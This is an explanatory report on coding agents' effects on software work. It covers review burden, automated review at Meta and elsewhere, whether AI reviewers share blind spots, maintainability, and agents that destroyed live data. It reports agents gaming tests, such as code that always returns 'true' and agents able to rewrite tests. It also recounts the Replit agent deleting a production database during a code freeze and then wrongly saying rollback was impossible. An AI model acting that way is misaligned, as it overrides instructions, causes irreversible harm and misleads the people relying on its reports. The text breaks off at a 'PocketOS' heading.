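Chen and Stratton's study of 718 software companies, first released in January 2026 and revised in August, uses about 300 million work records from January 2021 to March 2026. Jellyfish, a company that sells analysis of engineering teams, supplied the records. On October 12, Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) passed on an Ars Technica report about the study.

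After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose 30%, pull requests 23% and commits 20%. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks teams closed once the work was in production, as well as whole features or projects. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases could easily be due to chance. The headline's "not more software" slightly overstates this result, because the paper rules out an increase in output of more than 12% but not a smaller one of, for example, 5%.

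Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no sign that the average task had grown. If tasks had grown, the count would understate the teams' progress.

Review time rose by 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on the study. Higher volume alone could explain the longer reviews. In the simple queue, 23% more arrivals lengthen the average time by 49% if the team was already using about 59% of its capacity, even when the changes are no harder to review. But higher volume cannot explain why a larger share of changes needed revision. That increase suggests that more of them arrived unfinished or unclear.

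Jellyfish said an earlier version of the research, covering 500 companies, showed that code quality did not seem to suffer. The two findings can both be true. If reviewers send back more changes and developers correct them, the code that enters the project may be as good as before, but reviewers spend more time on it.

### When the reviewer is a volunteer

A company employs both the programmer who saves time by using AI and the reviewer who loses time as a result, so it has a reason to correct this imbalance. In many open-source projects, a stranger submits the change and an unpaid maintainer reviews it. AI reduces the submitter's work to a few minutes, while the maintainer's work stays about the same or increases. The submitter has little reason to stop, even if most of their submissions are useless.

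The shift from writing code to reviewing it began with autocomplete. Xu and colleagues studied Microsoft-owned open-source projects after GitHub released an early version of Copilot in June 2021. That version officially supported only some programming languages, so they compared projects and contributors using those languages with others using unsupported ones. Contributors who had previously been least active made 43.5% more commits and 17.7% more pull requests. Core contributors reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer commits. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework before the projects accepted them.

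The researchers conclude that reviewing took experienced people away from programming, but the rise in the number of reviews explains only part of the drop in programming. If a core contributor spends ten hours a week reviewing and ten programming, 6.5% more reviewing takes about 40 minutes, while a 19% drop in programming is nearly two hours. Each review may have taken longer, which a count of reviews doesn't show, or the core contributors may have cut back for other reasons. The researchers also couldn't tell who used Copilot, and contributors to Microsoft's projects may differ from volunteers elsewhere.

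Reviewers don't seem to object to AI code as such. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries. Respondents said their willingness to review an AI-written pull request depended on whether it had a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, and evidence that someone had checked it beyond the automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge.

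Rahman and colleagues distinguish reviewability from correctness. A correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains why the project needs it, because the reviewer then has to work that out. If the author says plainly what is missing, even an incomplete change can be easy to review. They call the missing explanation, checking and ownership "reviewability debt". Unlike ordinary technical debt, it has to be cleared before the merge, usually by the reviewer.

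The survey records what people say they do, and a maintainer with forty open pull requests may be less patient than a respondent imagining one. But the answers are consistent with Chen and Stratton's data, in which a larger share of changes were sent back for revision. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and others, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI code than for human code. The company in the mandate study had no such increase, perhaps because the people submitting changes were colleagues who knew the code.

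### Merged within a minute or left without an answer

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars. People merged 28.3% of them within a minute. The median pull request in this group changed 68 lines, which nobody can review in under a minute. The researchers, however, take the fast merges as a sign that agents do very well at narrow tasks, which involve smaller changes and seldom touch important configuration files.

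Codex accounts for about 98% of these merges. Its pull requests merged that fast 42.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% for Claude, 1.0% for Devin and 0.1% for Copilot. As in Amplifying's sample, some users may have read the code before submitting it, but no second reviewer spent time on these pull requests.

Dao and colleagues describe the pull requests that didn't merge at once as more difficult. Projects accepted 68.7% of them, and some agents stopped responding after a person gave feedback, which the researchers call ghosting. This was rare by their strict definition. Among 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, 3.8% (about 90) were ghosted, meaning that the project rejected the pull request and no new commit followed within 14 days of the feedback. The rate was 10.0% for Codex and 0.9% for Devin.

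The definition leaves out pull requests that are still open but inactive, so the true rate of abandonment is higher. It may also include cases in which the feedback was a refusal that left the agent nothing to do. Dao and colleagues write in their abstract that agents frequently fail when they have to refine their work, but the 3.8% does not support "frequently". The pull requests come from a data set first described in July 2025, and newer agents may respond better to feedback.

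The researchers also trained a model to predict which pull requests would need the most reviewer attention, defined as the 20% with the most reviews and comments. The model used information available at submission, such as the number of lines and the types of file. The 20% of pull requests it ranked highest included 69% of those that needed the most attention. A program that read only the descriptions did barely better than guessing, so a maintainer can judge the work ahead better from the size of a change than from its description.

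The model predicts review effort less accurately in unfamiliar projects. Given two random pull requests, one that took a lot of effort to review and one that took little, it ranked the first higher 96% of the time when it had seen earlier pull requests from the same collection, but 83% of the time for projects it had never seen. Large changes also draw most of the comments, whether a person or an AI tool wrote them, and a large change may be worth the extra review.

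### Limits on outside submissions

Maintainers can reduce the queue by accepting fewer submissions, and some have done so. In January 2026, the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ended its bug bounty, a program that paid people for reporting security flaws. Xu and colleagues write that AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the project and used up reviewers' attention without leading to anything it could act on. Like AI-generated code, these reports take up reviewers' time, because a maintainer has to investigate a plausible description of a flaw before dismissing it.

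Ending the payments removes the reason to send hundreds of reports in the hope that one pays. It also removes the reward for researchers who find real flaws, and some of them may spend their time elsewhere. A project could be worse off if it avoids ten useless reports but also misses one serious warning.

More projects have written rules about AI than have closed a channel. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Hora and Robbes, who found such rules in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those rules, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 74% require a person to be involved and 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects refuse AI-generated code altogether because they worry about its origin, its quality or who is responsible for it. Others let contributors use any tool as long as they understand the change, have tested it and will maintain it.

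The queue example supports limiting submissions, because small reductions help most when a team is near capacity. If a team can review 10 changes a day and receives 9.6, turning away 1.6 a day cuts the average turnaround from 2.5 days to half a day, which also benefits the contributors whose changes remain in the queue. Requiring contributors to explain and test their changes also returns that work to the people who can do it with the least effort.

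The main argument against shutting out outside contributors is that some of them may later become maintainers. An older study by Pinto and others, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of commits. A project that shut them out would lose little code at first, but it would have fewer people to choose from when its maintainers left. Rahman and colleagues also cite a survey in which about 30% of respondents whose pull requests had been rejected said the experience had discouraged them.

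Newcomers may already find it harder to get their contributions merged. Afroz and others studied 294 projects and found that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18% below the level expected without AI contributions, according to Rahman and colleagues. Maintainers may be rejecting more poor submissions, which would be reasonable, or they may have become suspicious of anyone they don't know. The survey's respondents said they judged newcomers more by how they took part in the current review than by their reputation. Newcomers can meet that standard only if a maintainer has time to start a discussion with them.

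Rules that depend on the sender's honesty are also hard to enforce. A maintainer usually can't tell whether a careful-looking change came from an AI, and people who send code they haven't read may be the least likely to admit it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion during review, though those projects may have been better organised to begin with.

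Projects can limit the size or number of open pull requests without guessing who wrote the code. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging changes that add more than 500 lines and quickly rejecting complex ones that arrive without a plan. They acknowledge that this could penalise necessary large reorganisations, so they propose exempting changes linked to a task the project has already recorded. A newcomer would therefore ask the maintainers whether they want a large change before having an agent write it.

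## Whether automated review can replace human review

Automated reviewers already do some of the work of human reviewers. Meta uses them to merge hundreds of thousands of low-risk changes, many of which no person has read. There is much less evidence that they can replace people for other changes. Maintainers of open-source projects had more to review after they started using an AI reviewer, and in a large company survey, developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up. A few teams have stopped requiring human review altogether, but their accounts give no failure rates.

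### What an automated reviewer does

An automated reviewer typically receives the lines that a pull request adds and removes, some of the surrounding code, the author's description and any standing instructions from the team. It returns a summary and comments on particular lines, which may point out a bug, a security flaw or a simpler solution. Unlike static analysis tools, these reviewers use a language model to interpret the code, so they can notice that the code takes 20% off for a gift card when the description asks for 20 euros off.

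Some teams have an automated review tool comment alongside a human reviewer, who makes the decision. Others use the tool to sort changes by risk so that people read the riskiest ones first, and others let it approve changes alone. A false alarm wastes a human reviewer's time, but if the tool approves changes alone, any fault it misses enters the project unless another check stops it.

Human review has purposes besides finding faults. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists spreading knowledge, keeping a team aware of each other's work and sharing ownership of the code. A person who approves a change also takes some responsibility for it. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses. Of the respondents who compared review now with review before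 AI, 62% said it felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee hesitated to let a review agent work alone because reading pull requests was the main way to follow what was happening in the product.

### AI comments beside a human reviewer

GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests, in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers of Python projects who started using it with 1,902 who did not, applying difference-in-differences to monthly data from March 2024 to February 2026.

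After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. Copilot's own comments may account for part of the 14%, but a maintainer still has to read or dismiss them. The 10% figure probably understates the increase for maintainers who review few pull requests, because the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms. On their estimate, someone who would have reviewed one pull request a month reviews about 1.2, a rise of 20%.

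Xu and colleagues propose that the tool attracts contributions because contributors can expect quick, predictable feedback without having a colleague judge them, which makes submitting a change easier. A maintainer still makes the final decision on each change. The timing partly supports this explanation. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, but soon returned to their earlier level and eventually fell below the comparison group's, while those from bot accounts kept rising. Most of these bots were simple programs that follow fixed rules, and only 13 of the 119 were coding agents.

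Some of the first-month jump might have happened without Copilot. Maintainers can only start using it for review in a month when they have a pull request to review, and some may turn it on because work is piling up. The researchers excluded each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request to reduce this bias, but a busy month usually includes several pull requests.

Pull requests from people merged slightly faster with Copilot's review. At any given moment, they were about 4% more likely to merge than pull requests without it. They also became smaller after adoption, which may have sped up merging. Bot pull requests with Copilot's review were 21.5% less likely to merge at any given moment. However, the comparison group contained both human and bot pull requests, so the bots rather than Copilot may explain the delay.

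The company survey also suggests that AI comments don't relieve the workload. Most respondents (82%) had used AI for review, and 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% thought it had made them worse. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume. Newman and colleagues think this is because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, not because AI causes the overload. More than half of respondents (54%) said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI.

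### Risk-based approval at Meta

Meta lets software approve some changes alone. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; "diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). An AI-written change normally has to pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law, and admit only approved sources of automated changes. If a change comes from one of Meta's preset prompts for an agent, that prompt must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days.
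2. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only changes in the safest 20% pass, or the safest 50% for prompts with a good record.
3. A language model reads the code and classifies each part of the change. It approves the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests. A single sign of risk, such as a suspected bug, sends the change to a person.

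Approved changes wait for a set time before merging so somebody can still reject them. Changes written by people face a stricter limit by default, and only the safest 5% qualify. Parts of the company can adjust these limits, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

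RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to fail, which could explain most of the difference in those ratios. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes cause an incident. Six of the 10 are among the 100 flagged changes, a rate of 6%, and four are among the other 900, a rate of 0.44%. The unflagged changes therefore fail about 14 times less often, even if the same people review both groups. RADAR usually selects more strictly than this and applies further checks.

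The results show that Meta can identify safe changes, but they don't show that its AI reviewer finds faults as well as a person would. That may be enough for routine changes, which have few serious faults for a human reviewer to find. Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, although such judgments are easier to make in hindsight. A stronger test would randomly send some eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the failure rates.

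Meta also relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer, but they give only one failure rate for all 535,290 changes, so it is unclear whether failures became more common after Meta relaxed the limit. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than three or four times as long. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower.

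### Software built without human review

StrongDM, a security software company, has an AI team whose founding rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy (2026), the company's technology chief, explains the rule in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Willison (2026) connects the practice with Dan Shapiro's term "Dark Factory", which refers to development in which nobody looks at the code.

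The team checks its software by testing what it does. Early on, its agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent can also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore often keeps its "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, outside the codebase. A language model estimates what share of scenario runs would satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Jira to run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

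This answers part of the case for human review, because a person reading code can also miss a fault that appears only when the program runs. But a scenario can reveal only the behaviour it exercises. If no scenario includes an attempt to open another customer's records, the software can satisfy every simulated user and still let an attacker read them.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that a team at OpenAI used Codex to write about a million lines of code for an internal product in five months. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People could review them but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own changes, requested further reviews from other agents and revised the code until every agent reviewer approved it.

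Codex also copied poor patterns already in the code. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", until the work took more time than they had. They then wrote down rules for the code and set agents to look for violations and open small pull requests to fix them. A reviewer can check most of these pull requests in under a minute. The team thus began reducing its technical debt continuously. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how well the program's structure will hold up over years. The product was also an internal test version with hundreds of users, so its failures would do less harm than failures in banking software, for example.

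Others want to keep people in the process. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, a software-security organisation, and Debian, which makes a Linux operating system, require human review of every pull request for reasons of security and responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upends how people assign responsibility for software and that regulation isn't prepared for it. *Harness Engineering*, a response to OpenAI's account, takes a middle position, arguing that teams should direct human effort to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it. RADAR is close to that position in practice.

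In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed practitioners' articles and Reddit threads. They used a language model to label the arguments and mapped 67 claimed causal relationships. Practitioners expected full automation to speed up review, but disagreed about whether it improves or harms quality and security. One source reported that an AI reviewer caught about 82% of planted bugs, while another said that such tools flag poor style but miss faults that appear only under heavy load. The study can't settle which side is right because it records opinions, some of them from people who sell the tools.

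Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged agent pull requests on GitHub with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the human level of about 14% by early 2026. However, in 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. By comparison, 21.5% of human pull requests were examined only by their author. Amplifying did not count such checks as review, which largely explains why it found no human reviewer for 54.5% of its sample.

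### Whether the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots

The main technical objection to having AI review AI-written code is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family share training data and design, so a second model adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, 9% of faults get past both, but if they always miss the same faults, 30% do.

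*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested automated review on 116 programming-contest problems, using two models that have since been superseded. One model wrote a solution, then either the same model or the other reviewed it without running it and returned a final version. The table shows how many solutions passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Review by the same model | Review by the other model |
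|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed solutions, and Claude repaired 26 of them. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten failures. A model can therefore find many of its own mistakes, and a different model was only slightly better at it. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's code, it broke 13 working solutions, more than the three it repaired. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it had written the code itself.

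The reviewer always returned a complete program, so some repairs may have come from a second attempt at the problem rather than from spotting the fault. That format also made it easy to break working code. But models raise needless objections in ordinary review too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often reject correct code as failing its requirements, and that more detailed instructions can make them report faults that don't exist.

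Tests of older models support the objection more strongly. *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each least successful at repairing insecure code they had written themselves.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much reviewers' findings overlap. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that contained 150 planted errors. When two sessions of the same model reviewed the work, both found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found. When the reviewers were different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

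This is evidence that a model has some of the same blind spots each time it is used, but the difference is moderate. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. Planted errors also can't show whether a model overlooks mistakes it makes naturally, and only a third of the material was code. None of the records of reviews by the writer's own model include that model's original output, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

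Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) examined programs from 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. The programs' failures clustered in a few recurring types of bug, even when the programs looked quite different. Combining three programs by majority vote still improved reliability on average, so their errors did not overlap completely. Human programmers have the same problem to some extent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers who worked separately from one specification produced programs that sometimes failed on the same inputs.

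Giving the reviewer separate evidence may help more than changing the model. A model that sees only the code has no way to check that the gift card was meant to take off 20 euros, even if it was trained differently from the model that wrote the code. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios in which different models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the check used independent sources. StrongDM's outside scenarios also provide separate evidence, as long as they don't repeat the writer's misunderstanding of the task.

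## Whether people can maintain code an AI wrote

Teams that let AI review and merge code save time, but their programmers lose one way of learning how the software works. Some researchers and practitioners fear that teams will end up with programs nobody understands well enough to change. In experiments, people understood code less well when an AI tool wrote it for them, which supports part of this fear. But in a controlled experiment, developers took no longer to extend a stranger's code if the stranger had used AI. These findings come from small programs and tasks that mostly took a few hours or less, so they are weak evidence about large systems that teams maintain for years.

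### Why clear code can still be costly

The argument goes back to *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur held that the main aim of programming is to build an understanding of how the program solves the problem, rather than to produce program text. He called this understanding a theory, and argued that a program's code decays if people modify it without grasping its theory.

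One of his examples concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second team set out to extend it, using full documentation and long written discussions of the design. The team still proposed several additions that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested easy solutions that the existing structure allowed. The difficulty long predates AI coding tools.

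Suppose the online shop's code rejects gift cards on orders above 500 euros. The rule is one clear line, and static analysis finds nothing wrong with it. But if nobody remembers whether the limit is there to prevent fraud, to satisfy the payment company or because of a forgotten test, a programmer who wants to remove it has to spend a day asking around or risk removing something the shop needs. The extra day is the result of technical debt that no measure of the code can detect.

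Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses "cognitive debt" for this kind of problem, in which a team loses its shared understanding. In a passage that Willison quotes, she writes that AI agents may produce code that is easy to understand while the people involved have "simply lost the plot". In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she discusses it alongside technical debt and intent debt, which is roughly a lack of recorded goals and reasons. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) uses the title term for the gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands.

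Other writers use "cognitive debt" to mean a decline in people's skills or mental effort, as Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) note in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. That decline needs separate evidence from a lack of knowledge about a particular program, because a highly skilled programmer can know nothing about a given program, and someone who knows one program well may be unable to learn another.

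### Extending a stranger's code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code is harder to take over when its author had AI help. They recruited volunteers between October 2024 and January 2025, and 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, submitted working solutions.

In the first phase, developers wrote 76 solutions that added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. They used AI for 39 of the solutions, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and wrote the other 37 without it. In the second phase, the researchers randomly gave these solutions to 75 new developers, who had to extend the recipe search again without AI. Forty of them received code that had been written with AI.

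| Second-phase result | Code by AI users | Code by others |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' own rating of their productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference in time ran from 90 minutes less with the AI users' code to 38 minutes more, so working with that code could take about a fifth longer or much less time. The researchers had planned for at least 128 people in this phase but had only 75, so they could reliably detect only fairly large effects. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on people's own estimates of their time.

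In the first phase, participants who preferred to work with AI did so, and the two sets of code therefore came from somewhat different groups of developers. The AI users included more Java beginners. If anything, that should have made their code harder to extend, so the difference between the groups probably isn't hiding a harmful effect of AI on maintainability. The quality score belongs to CodeScene, where Borg works, but the time result doesn't depend on that score.

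The experiment does not test most of what concerned Naur. Every developer in the second phase was new to the code, whoever had written it, and none could ask the author. The results are evidence that AI-assisted code is about as readable to a newcomer as other code, but they don't measure what a team loses when its own members stop writing the code. The tools also predate widespread use of coding agents, and nobody gave the whole first task to an autonomous agent. Borg and colleagues warn that cognitive debt may build up even if the code stays in good order.

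### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied the loss of skill in an experiment that Anthropic supported. In it, 52 developers used Trio, a Python library that was new to them, to write programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and then took a quiz without AI.

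The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. In the paper, the gap is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap is sizeable either way and unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most when generated code fails. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think resolving these errors taught people how the library works.

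Scores in the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
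| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the assistant repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, which suggests that understanding depends on thinking about the code rather than on time spent entering it. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better at learning libraries. Anthropic doesn't claim that the approach caused the difference in scores between the groups.

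The experiment also lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so the result may not be limited to beginners.

### Understanding code one has delegated

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to have a stronger effect than a chat assistant, because agents leave people with less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent, but measured how well people understood their own code rather than a new library. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

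The agent users produced more accurate games in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a difference researchers conventionally call large. Beginners with the agent submitted games as accurate as those of more knowledgeable students but understood their own games less well, so a teacher or manager couldn't have told the two groups apart by the results.

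The agent users did worse on three of the four kinds of question. The exception was the kind closest to maintenance, which asked how the website would behave if somebody changed some of the code. Other questions asked people to recall which elements their files contained, which a maintainer could look up.

Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. The agent users did slightly better than the others, apparently because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the agent users did worse than the others. This adjustment is open to question because the agent had partly produced that accuracy. A student who wrote an equally good game by hand may have been more skilled than the background quiz could measure.

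Oertel and colleagues came closest to measuring debugging time. In November 2026 they reported an experiment in which 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one small Java function by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. The researchers then planted faults in both functions and in a third the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them. The participants did not know about this task in advance.

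| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People took about 28% longer to find each fault in their AI-assisted code than in their handwritten code, a barely statistically significant difference. Part of the advantage of handwritten code came from memory, and that part may fade within weeks. People said they found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in their AI-assisted code.

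Writing the function took an average of 14.5 minutes with AI and almost 25 minutes without it. Searching for a fault took AI users 30 seconds (28%) longer, so it would take about 20 searches to lose the ten minutes saved, although AI users also missed more faults. The delay might matter more in larger programs. If a fault that normally takes four hours to find also took 28% longer, the delay would be more than an hour.

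The experiment shows how much it helps to have worked on a function, even by prompting. People were slowest with code they hadn't seen, but those times don't measure the effect of AI authorship, because AI had written that code in two of the three tasks and no separate group had unseen human code for the same tasks. None of these studies compared how long people take to debug unfamiliar AI code and unfamiliar human code.

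Oertel and colleagues summarise two smaller studies with less clear results. In a study of 15 people by Qiao and others, Copilot improved performance on an existing program but not comprehension. Alakmeh and others found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people, though those who let the AI lead struggled without it.

### Inherited code and explanations on request

Unfamiliar AI code may not be a new problem, since teams have always had to maintain code by people who left. The handover experiment supports this view, because strangers did about as well with AI users' code as with other code. Oertel and colleagues also found that people located faults about twice as fast in code they had generated as in unseen code, so a programmer who delegates a function to AI and stays on the team probably knows it better than a successor would.

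The reply is weaker on the amount of code. At the average speeds in that experiment, a programmer with AI writes 1.7 functions in the time it takes to write one by hand. If missed faults are a rough guide to what people fail to understand, the poorly understood part grows from 0.115 of a function to 1.7 × 0.20, or 0.34. That is about three times as much, even though understanding of each function fell only slightly. This assumes that people spend all the time they save writing more code, but they could spend some of it reading instead.

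People also rarely leave a team all at once, so when one of six programmers leaves, the replacement can ask the other five how the code works. If an agent wrote a module and nobody read it, a new programmer has no colleague who can explain it.

AI models can explain code on demand, which seems to help newcomers. Eight participants in Borg and colleagues' experiment said AI had helped them learn the unfamiliar tools or the project. Storey accepts that deliberate use of AI may make a team's thinking more visible. But the evidence that explanations improve understanding is mixed. People who asked for explanations scored well in Shen and Tamkin's study. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project had the lowest average comprehension of any prompting group, though they may have asked because they were already confused.

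Better models may still be unable to explain why a piece of code does what it does. A model can read the gift-card code and report that it rejects orders above 500 euros, but if nobody recorded the reason for that limit, the model has to guess it, and a plausible guess may be worse than none. A team can avoid much of this problem by writing down its reasons when it makes a decision, whether a person or an agent writes the code.

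### What rests on argument

No one has yet directly tested Storey's central claim that whole teams lose their shared understanding. Her evidence includes a student team she coached and practitioners who, she reports in *Cognitive debt*, told her they faced the problem. These reports make the claim plausible, but the practitioners were responding to posts that had already suggested the explanation. The reports also can't show how common or serious the problem is.

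Participants in the experiments also had to work without AI when they were tested, which is no longer how most programmers work. A team with a capable agent may not need to understand every function, particularly since agents extend their own working code about as well as they extend code written by people. The lost understanding matters most when the agent fails, or when somebody has to decide what the software should do. People still did most of the maintenance on the agent-written files that Sawada and colleagues followed.

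A better test would randomly assign parts of a real system to people or agents, let the team work for six months, and then time the team as it repairs faults in each part with its usual tools. It should also record whether anyone had read the agents' code, because a team that reviews every change carefully may have much less trouble with repairs than one that merges changes unread.

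## Coding agents that destroyed live data

A team may have no time to stop a command that an agent is already running, whereas it can review code it doesn't understand at its own pace. Since 2025, several users of coding agents have reported that an agent deleted a live database or thousands of files without being asked to. In the two best-known cases, the owners eventually got their data back.

The cases tend to follow the same sequence, though not all of them include every step:

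1. An agent runs into an obstacle, or mistakes part of the live system for a test copy.
2. It has, or finds, a credential (a password or digital key) that allows far more than the task requires.
3. It runs a command that it cannot undo.
4. The backups turn out to be old or incomplete, or the same command deletes them too.

These failures come from actions an agent takes while developing software, not from debt in the code, so well-organised code doesn't protect against them. Code review doesn't help much either, because reviewers examine the agent's proposed change, usually after the agent has finished running commands.

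### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on social media that Replit's agent had deleted his production database. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent did this during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system, and despite instructions not to touch anything. It then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, would be impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

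The deletion went through, so the agent must have had permission to delete the database, whatever its instructions were. People can also break a code freeze, but a programmer who knows about one will rarely wipe a database by accident during it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the agent, so nothing else prevented the deletion when the agent disobeyed.

The agent's advice could have made a temporary loss permanent, because Lemkin might have believed it and started rebuilding the database by hand while a usable copy was still available. Somebody who has just lost data is likely to ask the agent for help, but its answer about recovery may be no more reliable than the action that caused the loss.

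### PocketOS

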